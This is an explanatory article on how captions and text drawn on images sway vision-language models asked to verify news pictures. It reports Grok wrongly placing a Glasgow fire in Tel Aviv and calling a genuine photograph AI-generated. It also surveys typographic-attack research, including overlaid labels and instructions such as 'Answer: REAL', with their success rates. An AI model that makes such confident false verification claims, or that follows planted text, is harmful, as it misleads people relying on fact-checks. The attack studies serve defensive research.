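# Misleading captions and overlaid text in AI image verification

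## What a vision-language model is given when asked about a picture

A vision-language model is a program, built around a large language model, that takes images and text (and often video) as input and answers in text. The chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on such models, and people ask them whether a photograph they found online is real, for example, or whether a video shows the event its poster claims. The picture almost always comes with a caption, a title drawn across the frame, or the user's own idea of what is happening, and these words can change the model's answer even when the picture stays the same.

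### The Glasgow fire

On 8 March 2026, eight days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. The same day, a Turkish-language account on X posted video of the fire as footage from Israel. *False claims of assassinations and fires*, by EBU Spotlight, the verification service of Europe's public broadcasters, gives the caption as "Firefighting efforts continue in Tel Aviv, aglow from Iranian missiles."

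Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, replies publicly to people who address it under a post. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that users asked it "what do you think about it?" In a reply that has since been deleted, Grok described firefighters at a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building and called the scene consistent with reports of Iranian missile debris. It later said the fire was from 2024, but still placed it in Tel Aviv.

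Another user asked Grok whether a photograph of the same fire was real. It was, but Grok repeatedly said that AI had generated it, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). The British fact-checkers matched the video to a Vyro Media clip that the BBC had also used, and traced the photograph to a street near the station. They don't say what text, if any, accompanied the photograph, so there isn't enough evidence to blame a caption for that error.

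People who ask "is this real?" may be asking about authenticity or context. Authenticity is whether a camera recorded the picture or someone generated or altered it. Context is whether the picture shows the event, place and date claimed for it. The Glasgow video is an out-of-context image, meaning a genuine picture presented with a false claim about what it shows. Grok misjudged the context of the video and the authenticity of the photograph.

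Out-of-context footage is difficult for any checker that mainly looks for signs of forgery, because it has none. It can also match its false caption fairly well. Full Fact's *Video shows US warehouse explosion not delayed missile detonation in Israel* examines a clip that people shared as an unexploded Iranian missile in Tel Aviv going off as firefighters approached. The clip does show firefighters and explosions, but the fire was in a warehouse in Maywood, California, in June 2016, and the explosions happened when water hit burning magnesium.

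### From picture to tokens

A language model works on tokens, units of text about the size of a word or part of one. Inside the model, each token is a vector, a long list of numbers. To use a language model on pictures, developers have to turn each picture into vectors of the same kind.

In Gemma 3, a model whose weights Google has published, a separate network called the vision encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 pixels on a side. It produces a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces the grid to 16 by 16, or 256 vectors, and a matrix multiplication then makes each one the same length as the vectors that stand for words. The software inserts the resulting vectors, called visual tokens, into the prompt. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives these figures for Gemma 3.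 *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same insertion step in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL model family, where the image vectors go into the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token" (an embedding is the vector for a token).

From there on the model handles one sequence. It picks each word of its answer from a probability distribution of the form

*p*(next word | *v*₁, …, *v*₂₅₆, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ)

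where the *v*s are visual tokens and the *t*s are text tokens: the caption, the question, and whatever part of the answer the model has already written. In each layer a mechanism called attention lets one position draw on others, with weights that depend on their content and position. Training determines what earns a high weight. The formula has no separate place for evidence and for claims about the evidence.

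The image is also compressed. In the Gemma 3 example, each visual token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a distant shop sign may share a token with the brickwork around it, though the boundary isn't strict because the encoder mixes information between patches. The Tel Aviv caption takes up perhaps fifteen tokens, which directly concern where the fire was.

Not every model works this way. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) separates designs that combine image and words before the main network starts from designs that merge them in its intermediate layers. Qwen3-VL does some of both. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token in the input sequence, and it also adds features from three depths of the vision encoder directly into the first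 three layers of the language model. Its successor, Qwen3.5, was trained on a mix of text, image and video tokens, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). The caption enters the model as ordinary text in all of these designs, even though they handle the image differently.

The model can still tell pictures from words. It has position codes for where each patch sat in the image, and it has had plenty of training in telling the two apart. But the caption carries no mark to show that nobody has checked it.

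Messages do carry some labels, but these help determine which instructions the model should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives every message a role, such as developer, user or tool. The user role is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Quoted text, images and tool outputs carry no authority by default, so the model should ignore instructions it finds inside them. This rule covers a caption that orders the model to answer "Tel Aviv", but not one that merely places a fire in Tel Aviv, because that caption contains no instruction.

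A caption's text cannot prove where it came from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), a study whose tasks were all in text, separates three notions of a message's origin: the origin the text asserts, the message's position in the conversation, and an origin verified by something outside the text. If an honest source and an impostor could both have written the same text, no rule based only on the text can determine which of them did, so any extra trust the model gives the honest source also goes to the impostor. A cryptographic tag checked outside the conversation would solve this, but an ordinary caption on social media has none.

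Training may well push a model towards believing captions. The first stage for Qwen3-VL used about 67 billion tokens of image-caption pairs, visual knowledge and text-recognition data. When its developers assembled long documents that mix text and pictures, they removed passages where the two fitted poorly. This is a sensible way to teach a model what words refer to, but it also means that the captions a model sees in training mostly fit their pictures.

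### How the words arrive, and who writes them

| Route | Form in which it reaches the model | Who controls the words |
|---|---|---|
| The asker's message | Text in the user's turn | The person asking |
| The post's caption | Text that the app passes along, or that the asker pastes | Whoever posted or reposted the picture |
| Writing in the pixels | Part of the image, as visual tokens | For a street sign, whoever put it up; for an added title, whoever edited the file |
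| Speech and subtitles | Audio, a transcript, a subtitle track, or pixels in the frame | The speaker, or whoever dubbed or subtitled the clip |
| Retrieved pages | Text from a search tool | The writers of those pages, and the company whose search ranks them |

The person asking directly controls only the first row. Someone who wants to mislead can write in all the others, and often influences the first as well, because misled readers repeat the caption in their questions. For example, a reader who believed a caption with the wrong location might ask, "Is this the fire in Tel Aviv?"

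A model asked about a captioned picture may receive the caption without the picture. xAI's developer documentation page *X Search* describes a tool that lets Grok fetch a post together with its parent posts and replies. Viewing the images and videos in those posts requires a separate setting, which is off by default. If a developer keeps the defaults and asks Grok to look up a post, Grok will answer from the caption and replies without seeing the images or videos. The public Grok account on X may use different settings.

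An image can contain scene text, which the camera recorded, such as a street sign, and overlaid text, which someone added afterwards, such as a title or a subtitle. The model receives both as visual tokens, so stripping captions from the prompt doesn't remove them. Models read both kinds well because developers train them to. Qwen3-VL's developers collected 30 million images for text recognition alone. With video, the software may also add text to the input. Qwen3-VL puts a text timestamp before each group of frames, which counts seconds from the start of the clip and doesn't show when the video was filmed.

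Retrieved pages bring in text from more people than any other route. When RTÉ asked Grok how it verifies images, the answer included pattern recognition, cross-referencing, spotting artifacts, and looking things up in posts on X. A chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but the developer documentation confirms that a tool for searching X exists. During a war, a search of X may return the same false caption from twenty accounts, which can look like corroboration. The same search can also return a correction.

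### Why the picture rarely settles place or date

A burning building at night looks much the same in many cities. A legible sign or known façade can sometimes identify the place, if the checker recognises it or can compare it with a map. The date is harder to determine, because very little in a picture of a fire differs from one year to the next.

Nearly all the fact-checkers who settled these cases used evidence from outside the picture. EBU Spotlight looked into a video of a burning house that posts presented as the home of Benjamin Netanyahu's brother. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, turned up a Facebook post from 10 February with an address in Galloway, New Jersey, and the house was then easy to find on Google Maps. Another clip, supposedly of Tel Aviv in ruins in March, was already on Instagram on 31 January. An earlier copy like that refutes the claimed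 date, but failing to find one proves much less, because the search may have missed it.

A model can recognize famous footage from its training data without a search. This was not possible for the Glasgow fire, because people were asking about it within hours and no model had been trained on a picture of it. Without an outside match, the caption was the most specific information available about place and date, so it would be odd for a model to ignore it entirely.

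How much should it count? Kawada and Kellis write down what a perfectly rational receiver would do with a proposed answer from a source that is right with probability *r*. Applied to captions and put in terms of odds, a caption naming Tel Aviv should multiply the odds of Tel Aviv against some other city by

*r* / ((1 − *r*) × *e*)

where *e* is the share of the source's false captions on footage from that other city that name Tel Aviv. Take an account that is right half the time. If its errors fall evenly on 99 cities, *e* is 1/99 and the caption multiplies the odds by 99, which is strong evidence from a rather poor source. If nine in ten of its errors name Tel Aviv, the factor drops to about 1.1 and the caption is next to worthless.

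Those figures are invented, but the second case looks much closer to that week in March, when people were captioning images of a house in New Jersey, and even 2001 footage of the World Trade Center, with Israeli locations. False captions tend to name whatever place is in the news. A checker who knows this will heavily discount a Tel Aviv caption, but the prompt contains neither *r* nor *e*.

### Holding the picture fixed

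The Glasgow video case cannot prove that the caption caused Grok's answer, even though the answer repeats the caption's story. In August 2026 Full Fact published a trial in which its reporters asked several chatbots neutrally phrased questions about circulating claims, including the one about the Glasgow video. Grok again said the video showed an Iranian attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT matched it to a fire on a named street in Tel Aviv in October 2024, and a Gemini model also dated it to that month. A caption about Iranian missiles would not lead to October 2024, so those answers had some other source, perhaps a bad search result or invention. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts and not the image or video files, and that this mattered for interpreting the results. It does matter, because outsiders cannot tell what the models were given.

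A tester can check whether the words caused the answer by keeping the picture fixed and changing only the words. The tester gives a model the Glasgow clip with the Tel Aviv caption, then with a Glasgow caption, then with no caption, and asks the same question each time. If the place in the answer changes with the caption, the caption is responsible. If the model answers Tel Aviv all three times, something else caused the error.

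Something close to this happened by accident in June 2025, during an earlier round of fighting between Israel and Iran. While X users were asking Grok about a video that supposedly showed strikes on an airport in Tel Aviv, a community note, which is a correction written and rated by users, appeared under the post. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) puts the first sighting of the note at 2:39 p.m. and Grok's first citation of it at 2:40. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, while other replies still called the footage real. This was not a controlled experiment, because the users' questions varied, but the timing and the citations leave little doubt that the note changed those 67 answers. Notes do not always correct Grok's answers, however. RTÉ reports that Grok kept placing a genuine Tehran clip in California after users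 had added a note.

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 5,500 questions about images, each with three kinds of added text. Matching text supports the right answer, corrupted text supports a particular wrong one, and irrelevant text comes from unrelated Wikipedia articles. The study also records each model's answers from the image alone and from the text alone. When those two answers differ, the model's answer to the combination shows which one it followed. Without the matching text, a model could do well by ignoring all added text, and the test would reward a model that disregards good evidence.

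With news pictures too, an answer that changes with the caption is not necessarily wrong, because a true caption should change it. The tester has to know where the picture comes from and try true words as well as false ones. Chatbots can also give different answers to identical input, so Deng and colleagues set their models to give the most probable answer each time. When the words are inside the image, changing them also changes some pixels. The closest equivalent to changing only a caption is to leave the scene as it was and replace the text with other text of the same size in the same place, so that both versions hide the same part of the picture.

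## Words placed inside the picture

A caption can get lost when someone downloads a picture and posts it again. Words drawn on the picture travel with the file.

### What counts as a typographic attack

A typographic attack is the addition of readable words to an image so that a model misjudges what it shows. *SceneTAP* (2024), a study of attack text that blends into its surroundings, defines success formally. A model *V* takes an image *I* and a question *q* and returns the answer *V*(*I*, *q*). The attacker writes text *t* somewhere in the image, which produces a new image *I*′. The attack succeeds if

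*V*(*I*′, *q*) = *t*

so the model has to give the attacker's words as its answer. This is too strict for verification, where a title such as "Tel Aviv tonight" might lead a model to answer "yes, this is genuine". Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, also count any case where added text turns a right answer into a wrong one.

Words in a picture can be scene text, such as a handwritten note that someone sticks on a clock before photographing it, or overlaid text, which is added to the image afterward. Either kind is an attack only if someone put it there to mislead the model, so a street sign with the right street name is not an attack.

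As with captions, an instruction to the model ("Answer: REAL") differs from a false claim about the picture ("REAL"). *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) studies attacks that use instructions, with 1,000 prompts from a safety benchmark. It counts an attack as successful if it gets past the model's safety rules. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22% of the prompts succeeded as images and 47% as ordinary text.

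A typographic attack uses a misleading label, which needs "no more technology than pen and paper", as OpenAI put it in 2021, but it only works on a model that can read. The older kind of attack on image classifiers changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, and the attacker usually needs a program to work out those changes.

Text added to an image lowers models' accuracy mainly through its meaning. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) altered only the added text in 600 attacked images. Two open models answered 57% of the questions correctly when the attack text was unchanged. Blurring the text, rotating it, or changing its font, contrast or size raised that to 65% on average. Removing the text or destroying its meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% the models scored on clean images.

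### How a written word misled CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021, turns a picture into one vector and a piece of text into another. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet so that a picture and its own text would get similar vectors. The model doesn't write answers, so to name an object, a user supplies candidate labels and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the picture's.

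Two months later, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of what individual units inside CLIP respond to. One unit responded to a picture of a spider, to the comic-book character Spider-Man, and to an image of the word "spider". If the same unit responds to a thing and to its name, writing the name might be enough to make the model report the thing. The researchers stuck false handwritten labels on household objects, and this often changed the model's classification.

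The researchers then automated the test. CLIP's top answer for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. When the word "pizza" was printed over the photograph eight times, the top answer became "pizza", at 83.7%. Across 1,000 photographs, adding the word "trash" made "waste container" the top answer 95.4% of the time while changing under 8% of the pixels. The added word didn't have to name the wrong answer, as "meow" produced "Siamese cat" in 46.5% of cases.

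CLIP measures how similar two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| |*y*|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A simplified example with two numbers per vector (real vectors have hundreds) shows how a written word can outweigh the object pictured. Suppose a photograph of a clock has the vector (0.9, 0.2), where the first number stands for clocks and the second for taxis. A note reading "taxi" beside the clock adds 1.0 to the second number.

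| Candidate label | Its vector | Score without the note: (0.9, 0.2) | Score with the note: (0.9, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a clock | (1, 0) | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| a taxi | (0, 1) | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| a clock with the word "taxi" on it | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.84 | 0.99 |

If the user offers only the first two labels, the note changes CLIP's answer from clock to taxi. But the first number is still 0.9, so the picture's vector has lost no information about the clock. The score for "clock" fell only because the vector now points partly towards "taxi". If the user also offered the third label, CLIP would label the picture correctly.

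*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment much like the one in the last row. CLIP was given labels that mentioned the added word, such as "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it". Accuracy on 500 attacked images rose by 30% for a smaller version of CLIP and 58% for a larger one, so some of the original failure came from the choice of labels. The question "real or fake?" also offers two labels, and neither describes a generated image with the word "real" on it.

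Wang and colleagues used the same geometry to choose better attack words. They reasoned that a small change is enough to move a picture to a label that is already nearby. Choosing words with vectors close to that of the picture raised the success rate by 21% over random words, with no word used twice across the set of pictures. Words chosen this way with CLIP also worked against InstructBLIP, a conversational model. Pictures that CLIP had recognised with high confidence were harder to attack.

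False captions in the news often have the same advantage, as when people passed off the Glasgow and Maywood fires as missile strikes.

### From CLIP to conversational models

Many conversational models use CLIP as their vision encoder. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) identifies components of these encoders that carry a disproportionate share of the information about written words. The language model that receives the encoder's output might still recognize that "taxi" is only written on a note, or the word might mislead it.

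*Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues, 2024) tests attacks written by models. The researchers asked GPT-4V, then OpenAI's vision model, to suggest a wrong answer for each picture and write a sentence supporting it. For one old Volkswagen, the text claimed the car was an Audi and explained its looks as an old design reimagined for the modern era. The researchers put the text in white margins above and below the picture, so that it covered none of the image, and gave the models multiple-choice questions about pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food.

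GPT-4V chose correctly 72.7% of the time without added text and 66.0% with a random wrong name. With the tailored name and explanation, its accuracy fell to 31.8%. The accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, an open model, fell from 50.8% to 9.9%. MiniGPT-4's fell the least, from 27.7% to 22.4%, probably because it read text in images poorly. An explanation written for a different picture barely strengthened the attack on GPT-4V, so the text had to suit the image.

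In the same study, Cheng and colleagues printed a wrong answer on each of 1,570 images and asked LLaVA 1.5 multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 36% on objects, from 90% to 60% on colours, from 74% to 40% on counting and from 88% to 46% on questions that needed general knowledge. Larger and more opaque text reduced accuracy more, but even text only 6 pixels high lowered accuracy on object naming by 11 points. The text reduced accuracy significantly in every colour and position they tried.

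These experiments used digital text. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) also tested handwriting, using 1,162 photographs of objects beside handwritten sticky notes. The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 attack words. Each has two other versions, one with the writing covered up and one with the same word added digitally. On average, the handwritten notes lowered the accuracy of 99 CLIP-type models by 26 percentage points, and the digital words lowered it by 36.

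The conversational models of 2025 varied widely on the handwritten notes. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 96.8% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 99.3% to 91.1%, while that of the smallest Gemma 3 model tested fell from 97.2% to 58.1%. The LLaVA models are easier to compare directly because they all use the same CLIP encoder. The CLIP model that the encoder comes from picked the right label on only 34% of the attacked photographs. LLaVA got 58% with a language model of 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 85% with one of 34 billion. The larger language model evidently made better use of the encoder's output, but size did not guarantee a better result, since a Llama model with 90 billion parameters got only 71%.

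By 2026, a sticky note was a weak test for a good model. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered 99% of the attacked SCAM questions correctly, but only 54.8% of the questions with self-generated attacks. Some of the errors on the self-generated attacks may be ordinary mistakes, because those questions ask for exact breeds and aircraft models, but a near-perfect score on SCAM doesn't mean that a model can handle misleading text in general.

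In the same study, text relevant to the question affected the answers much more than irrelevant text did, even when the irrelevant text described something that was really in the picture. By that reasoning, "Tel Aviv" on a picture of a fire should matter more when someone asks where the fire is than when someone asks how many fire engines are there.

### Text that people can read and models miss

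A model can also miss words that people can easily read. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images that each contain two texts in the same place, one in thin sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. In one image, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN". Ten people and six recent models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families tried to transcribe the texts.

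At 512 by 512 pixels, the human readers got both texts exactly right in 96% of the images. When told to transcribe everything, the models got the outlined text right in 80% to 99% of images and the shaded text in none. Telling them that there were two texts and how to look for the second one raised the best score on the shaded text to 1%. Several models returned a second text more often after this hint, but it was usually unrelated to the actual text.

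Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels reversed the result. The outlines vanished for both people and models, and the models read the shaded text correctly in 94% to 100% of cases. So the models can read shaded letters, but they almost never did when sharp letters lay on top.

The images all use one special font, and ordinary news pictures are rarely this contrived. But watermarks and stamps can overlap other writing in a similar way, so when a verifier asks a model to list all the text in a picture, the list may be incomplete. The size of the picture an app sends to the model may also affect which words the model recognizes.

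### When the words say "real" or "fake"

Identifying an object such as a clock is very different from judging a news photograph, and few tests use overlaid words about authenticity. *Nearly Solved?* (Levy and Liebmann, 2024) describes an early one, which added faint white text resembling a source file path to deepfakes and asked GPT-4o whether the images were manipulated. The text was only 7% opaque, and the attack worked 6.64% of the time. In some of the successful cases, GPT-4o cited a lack of evidence of manipulation and never mentioned the text, so users could not tell from its explanation what had changed the answer.

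Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, ran a much larger test with clearly visible text. They added a label ("REAL" or "FAKE"), an instruction ("Answer: REAL"), or a file path containing the word "real" or "fake" to both genuine and generated images. As a control, they added two random words, such as "piano basket". The table gives results for two commercial models on 2,500 images. Each figure is the percentage of verdicts correct without added text that became wrong with it.

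| Added text | GPT-5.4: genuine judged fake | GPT-5.4: fake judged genuine | Claude Sonnet 5: genuine judged fake | Claude Sonnet 5: fake judged genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 6.7 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| Label | 32.9 | 45.2 | 61.0 | 37.2 |
| Instruction | 32.5 | 57.8 | 35.4 | 40.2 |
| File path | 79.5 | 17.4 | 97.4 | 13.8 |

The plain-label row is the most relevant to misleading posts because the label contains no instruction. The label flipped between a third and three fifths of the correct verdicts, far more than random words did. Logos also flipped correct verdicts, to varying degrees.

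GPT-5.4 accepted 97% of the genuine images when they had no added text. Adding a file path containing "fake" would cut that to about 20%. The model detected only 49% of generated images without added text, and adding "Answer: REAL" would cut that to about 21%. Wrongly rejecting genuine images matters as much as missing generated ones, since someone who wants to discredit a real photograph of an atrocity could write "AI-generated" on it.

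The file path worked very well when it implied AI generation and poorly when it implied authenticity. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model accepts the first kind of path as evidence but dismisses the second as misleading. This is reasonable up to a point, because forgers have more reason to write "real" on a fake than photographers have to write "fake" on their own work, but anyone can add either word afterwards.

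In 42 of 48 comparisons, attacks succeeded more often when the models reasoned before answering. With Qwen3.8, an open model from Alibaba, the label "FAKE" flipped 42% of correct verdicts on genuine images when the model answered directly and 87% when it reasoned first. Some of the written reasoning cited the added text as evidence.

Larger models were not safer either. Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of the older Qwen3.5 on 200 images. Without added text, the largest caught 88% of the fakes and the smallest caught 50%. But adding the label "FAKE" flipped 89% of the largest model's correct verdicts on genuine images, compared with 57% of the smallest model's. Westerhoff and colleagues found roughly the opposite with sticky notes.

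The most likely explanation is that the picture settles only one of the two questions. If these two studies were the only evidence, I would call this a conjecture.

A clock beside a note still looks like a clock, and a stronger model can rely on that. A good generated image may contain little that shows it is fake, so the words can have more influence. Other results fit this account. Wang and colleagues found that pictures a model recognised confidently were harder to attack. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a specialised detector called Ivy-xDetector was more resistant on a set where it caught more of the fakes. "Answer: REAL" flipped 77% of its correct "fake" verdicts on a set where it caught 81% of the fakes, and still flipped 34% on one where it caught 99.8%.

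Added words can also correct errors. Lee and colleagues took 100 images that Ivy-xDetector had misjudged and overlaid each with an instruction containing the right answer. The instructions corrected 74% of the errors, while random words corrected 38%. The random words helped almost entirely with genuine images that the detector had labelled fake, so the detector seems to have treated any text as a sign of authenticity.

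### When the words name a place

The main test of how such text affects location estimates is *SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It started with 5,111 photographs containing signs or other writing and used an image editor to make four more versions of each. One version removes the selected text, and the other three replace it with text that suits the real location, unrelated text, or text that points to a different location. Twenty models then estimated the coordinates for every version.

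The median error rose from 282 km with the original text to 1,347 km with text pointing elsewhere. Among images whose false text could be matched to a point on the map, between 6.5% and 20.1% of the estimates landed within 50 km of the false place, depending on the model, so most of the wrong answers did not simply copy the location given in the text.

Compared with the version without text, misleading place names increased the average error by 1,577 km and unrelated text increased it by 959 km. Unrelated text may mislead because its language is a clue to location. Replacement text that suited the real place reduced the error by 379 km, and all 20 models did better with the original signs than with none. The models did best on unedited photographs whose signs identified a specific place, and editing the signs in those photographs worsened results the most.

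The models in this test had to give coordinates directly, without reasoning or searching, and did not have to judge whether a claim was true. The false words also looked like part of the street, whereas a title across a news clip looks like something an editor added. A model might give such a title either more or less weight for that reason.

None of these experiments changes a date. A test could put "March 2026" or "June 2016" over the same picture of a warehouse fire and ask when the fire happened. Since the picture contains little evidence of the year, the written date might well determine the answer.

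## How models weigh text against image when the two conflict

Most studies of conflicts between text and image put the text in the prompt rather than on the image. The usual measure is text dominance, which is how often a model's answer follows the text when the image supports a different one.

### "Blind faith in text"

Deng and colleagues coined this phrase to describe the behavior of ten models, four commercial and six open. The models answered questions about photographs, scanned documents and mathematical figures, and named the brand behind a website from a screenshot. For the websites, the added text was the page's code, and the corrupted version named an invented brand. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of the models, without added text and with corrupted text.

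| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 → 68.2 | 87.0 → 84.6 | 56.3 → 49.3 | 90.2 → 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 → 70.8 | 85.0 → 73.6 | 58.9 → 41.2 | 88.7 → 89.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 → 51.6 | 69.4 → 38.2 | 52.3 → 23.9 | 88.8 → 84.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 → 50.8 | 90.5 → 57.5 | 55.4 → 28.9 | 89.7 → 86.5 |
| Molmo-7B | 76.3 → 49.3 | 74.0 → 38.4 | 44.9 → 32.9 | 87.4 → 41.4 |

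Claude Sonnet lost 7 points on mathematics and little elsewhere, while Qwen2-VL-7B lost more than a third of its correct answers on everything except the websites. Scores fell even though the text came after a warning that it might be wrong. Irrelevant passages lowered no model's score on photographs by more than 4 points.

Deng and colleagues counted how often a model gave the answer supported by the text when its image-only and text-only answers differed. On photographs, the open model LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the text about 86% of the time, whether the text was right or wrong. GPT-4o followed correct text 69% of the time and incorrect text 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 50% and 10%.

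That doesn't prove GPT-4o could tell true text from false. When true text conflicts with a model's reading of a picture, the model has usually misread the picture, so the visual evidence in those cases was probably weak. Models tended to follow the text when their confidence was high in the text-only answer and low in the image-only answer, and to follow the image in the opposite case.

A larger language model helped somewhat. In LLaVA-NeXT models, the share of answers that followed corrupted text fell from 86% with 7 billion parameters to 74% with 13 billion and 68% with 34 billion. Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, followed all three kinds of text more often when the text came before the image. The app that builds the prompt decides this order, and the user usually can't see it.

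Deng and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie in the training data, because developers build these models on language models that have already learned from enormous amounts of text. Suppose training uses *N* text-only examples and *M* examples with images. Under certain assumptions, the upper limit on the model's expected error for inputs with images includes the term

*N* / (*N* + *M*) × *ε*

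where *ε* measures how far the model's errors on the two kinds of data can differ. The matching term for text-only inputs is *M* / (*N* + *M*) × *ε*. With nine text-only examples for every one with an image, the terms are 0.9*ε* for images and 0.1*ε* for text, so the guarantee is much looser for inputs with images.

This is a fairly weak argument for text dominance. It gives only an upper limit on the error, and the actual error could be lower. A model that makes many errors on images may also be misreading the pictures rather than following the text.

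### Models that follow the image

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, found the opposite tendency in some models. They put false captions on simple pictures, such as "A photo of a cat" on a picture of a dog, and told four open models to report either what the image showed or what the caption named.

InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision made far more mistakes when asked what the caption said than when asked what the image showed, a pattern Hua and colleagues call blind faith in the image. Qwen2.5-VL did well on both tasks with one set of ordinary photographs, identifying 91.7% of images and 86.0% of captions correctly. On CIFAR-10, it got 98.3% of captions right but only 34.5% of images. Weak visual evidence may be part of the reason, since CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels square.

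The models still encoded information from both the image and the caption. Hua and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input, and used them to recover both the pictured object and the captioned one with very high accuracy. Another probe detected whether the picture and caption agreed, with accuracy near 100% in the last layers. A probe shows only that the information is present, but the model may not use it when it answers.

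To find out what decides the answer, the researchers grouped the final-layer vectors by similarity and checked whether the groups followed the images or the captions. For example, if all the dog pictures ended up together whatever their captions, the image dominated the grouping. Models were more accurate when the grouping matched the source they were supposed to report, with a correlation of 0.94.

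To test whether the correlation was causal, Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of single attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer) by ten. On the ordinary photographs, changing one head in Qwen2.5-VL shifted the balance from image toward text, raising the model's accuracy on captions from 86.0% to 96.3% and lowering its accuracy on images from 91.7% to 73.5%.

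The same model family can favour the text on some conflicts and the image on others. In *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 55% of LLaVA-OneVision's answers agreed with the text and 33% with the image when the two conflicted. *Grounding on Request* (2026) reports that all three models it tested favoured the text on one set of conflicts, but both Qwen models favoured the image on two others.

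In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) made one source progressively harder to read and measured how far each model's preference moved towards the other. In one test, the sources were two different arithmetic problems, one typed and one shown as a picture of text. Five of six open models moved more when the typed problem was damaged. In another test, the sources were a chart and a report that contradicted it. All six open models moved more when the chart was damaged, as did GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash. A fixed preference for text or for images would not produce both results.

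### False captions on scientific figures

Some newer models resist false captions well when the picture contains the answer. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 charts from research papers. Each chart had a caption that was about 70% true but made two or three false claims about details secondary to the chart's main message. The wrong numbers were off by 20% to 40%.

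The models described the chart. For each false claim in the caption that a description addressed, GPT-4o judged whether the description agreed with the chart or the caption. The resistance score is the share of those claims on which the description agreed with the chart.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 both scored 0.89, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.74. Scores did not rise steadily with size among the Qwen3-VL models, which scored 0.43 with 8 billion parameters, 0.30 with 30 billion and 0.54 with 235 billion. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.38. Phi-4 Multimodal scored 0.05, which means it repeated nearly every false claim it mentioned.

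All eight models' descriptions still scored higher for quality with the partly false caption than with no caption, presumably because most of each caption was true.

A misleading caption is easier to catch on a chart, which shows the numbers that refute it, than on a photo of a fire at night, which rarely shows the name of the city. GPT-5.2 did much worse when the evidence was missing. When Oamen and colleagues blurred labels that nothing else in the chart could reveal and asked what they were, GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer 96% of the time and acknowledged uncertainty only 8% of the time.

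### Evidence, weight and prior

The clarity of an image matters far more when text contradicts it. Pan and colleagues tested a Qwen3-VL model on images blurred in steps. With the image alone, the heaviest blur lowered the model's accuracy from 85% to 65%. With contradicting text, blurring lowered the share of answers that agreed with the image from 47% to 3%.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, propose a formula that can explain this kind of collapse. They adapted it from research on how people combine sight with touch or hearing. It gives the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Zero means that they are equally likely, and a positive number favours the text:

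log-odds = *β*ₜ·*e*ₜ + *β*ᵥ·*e*ᵥ + *π*₀

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| *e*ₜ | Text evidence: how far the text moves the log-odds when there is no image | 3 |
| *e*ᵥ | Image evidence: how far the image moves them when there is no text (negative when it favours the image's answer) | −2 |
| *β*ₜ | The weight on text evidence when both sources are present | 0.6 |
| *β*ᵥ | The weight on image evidence when both sources are present | 0.8 |
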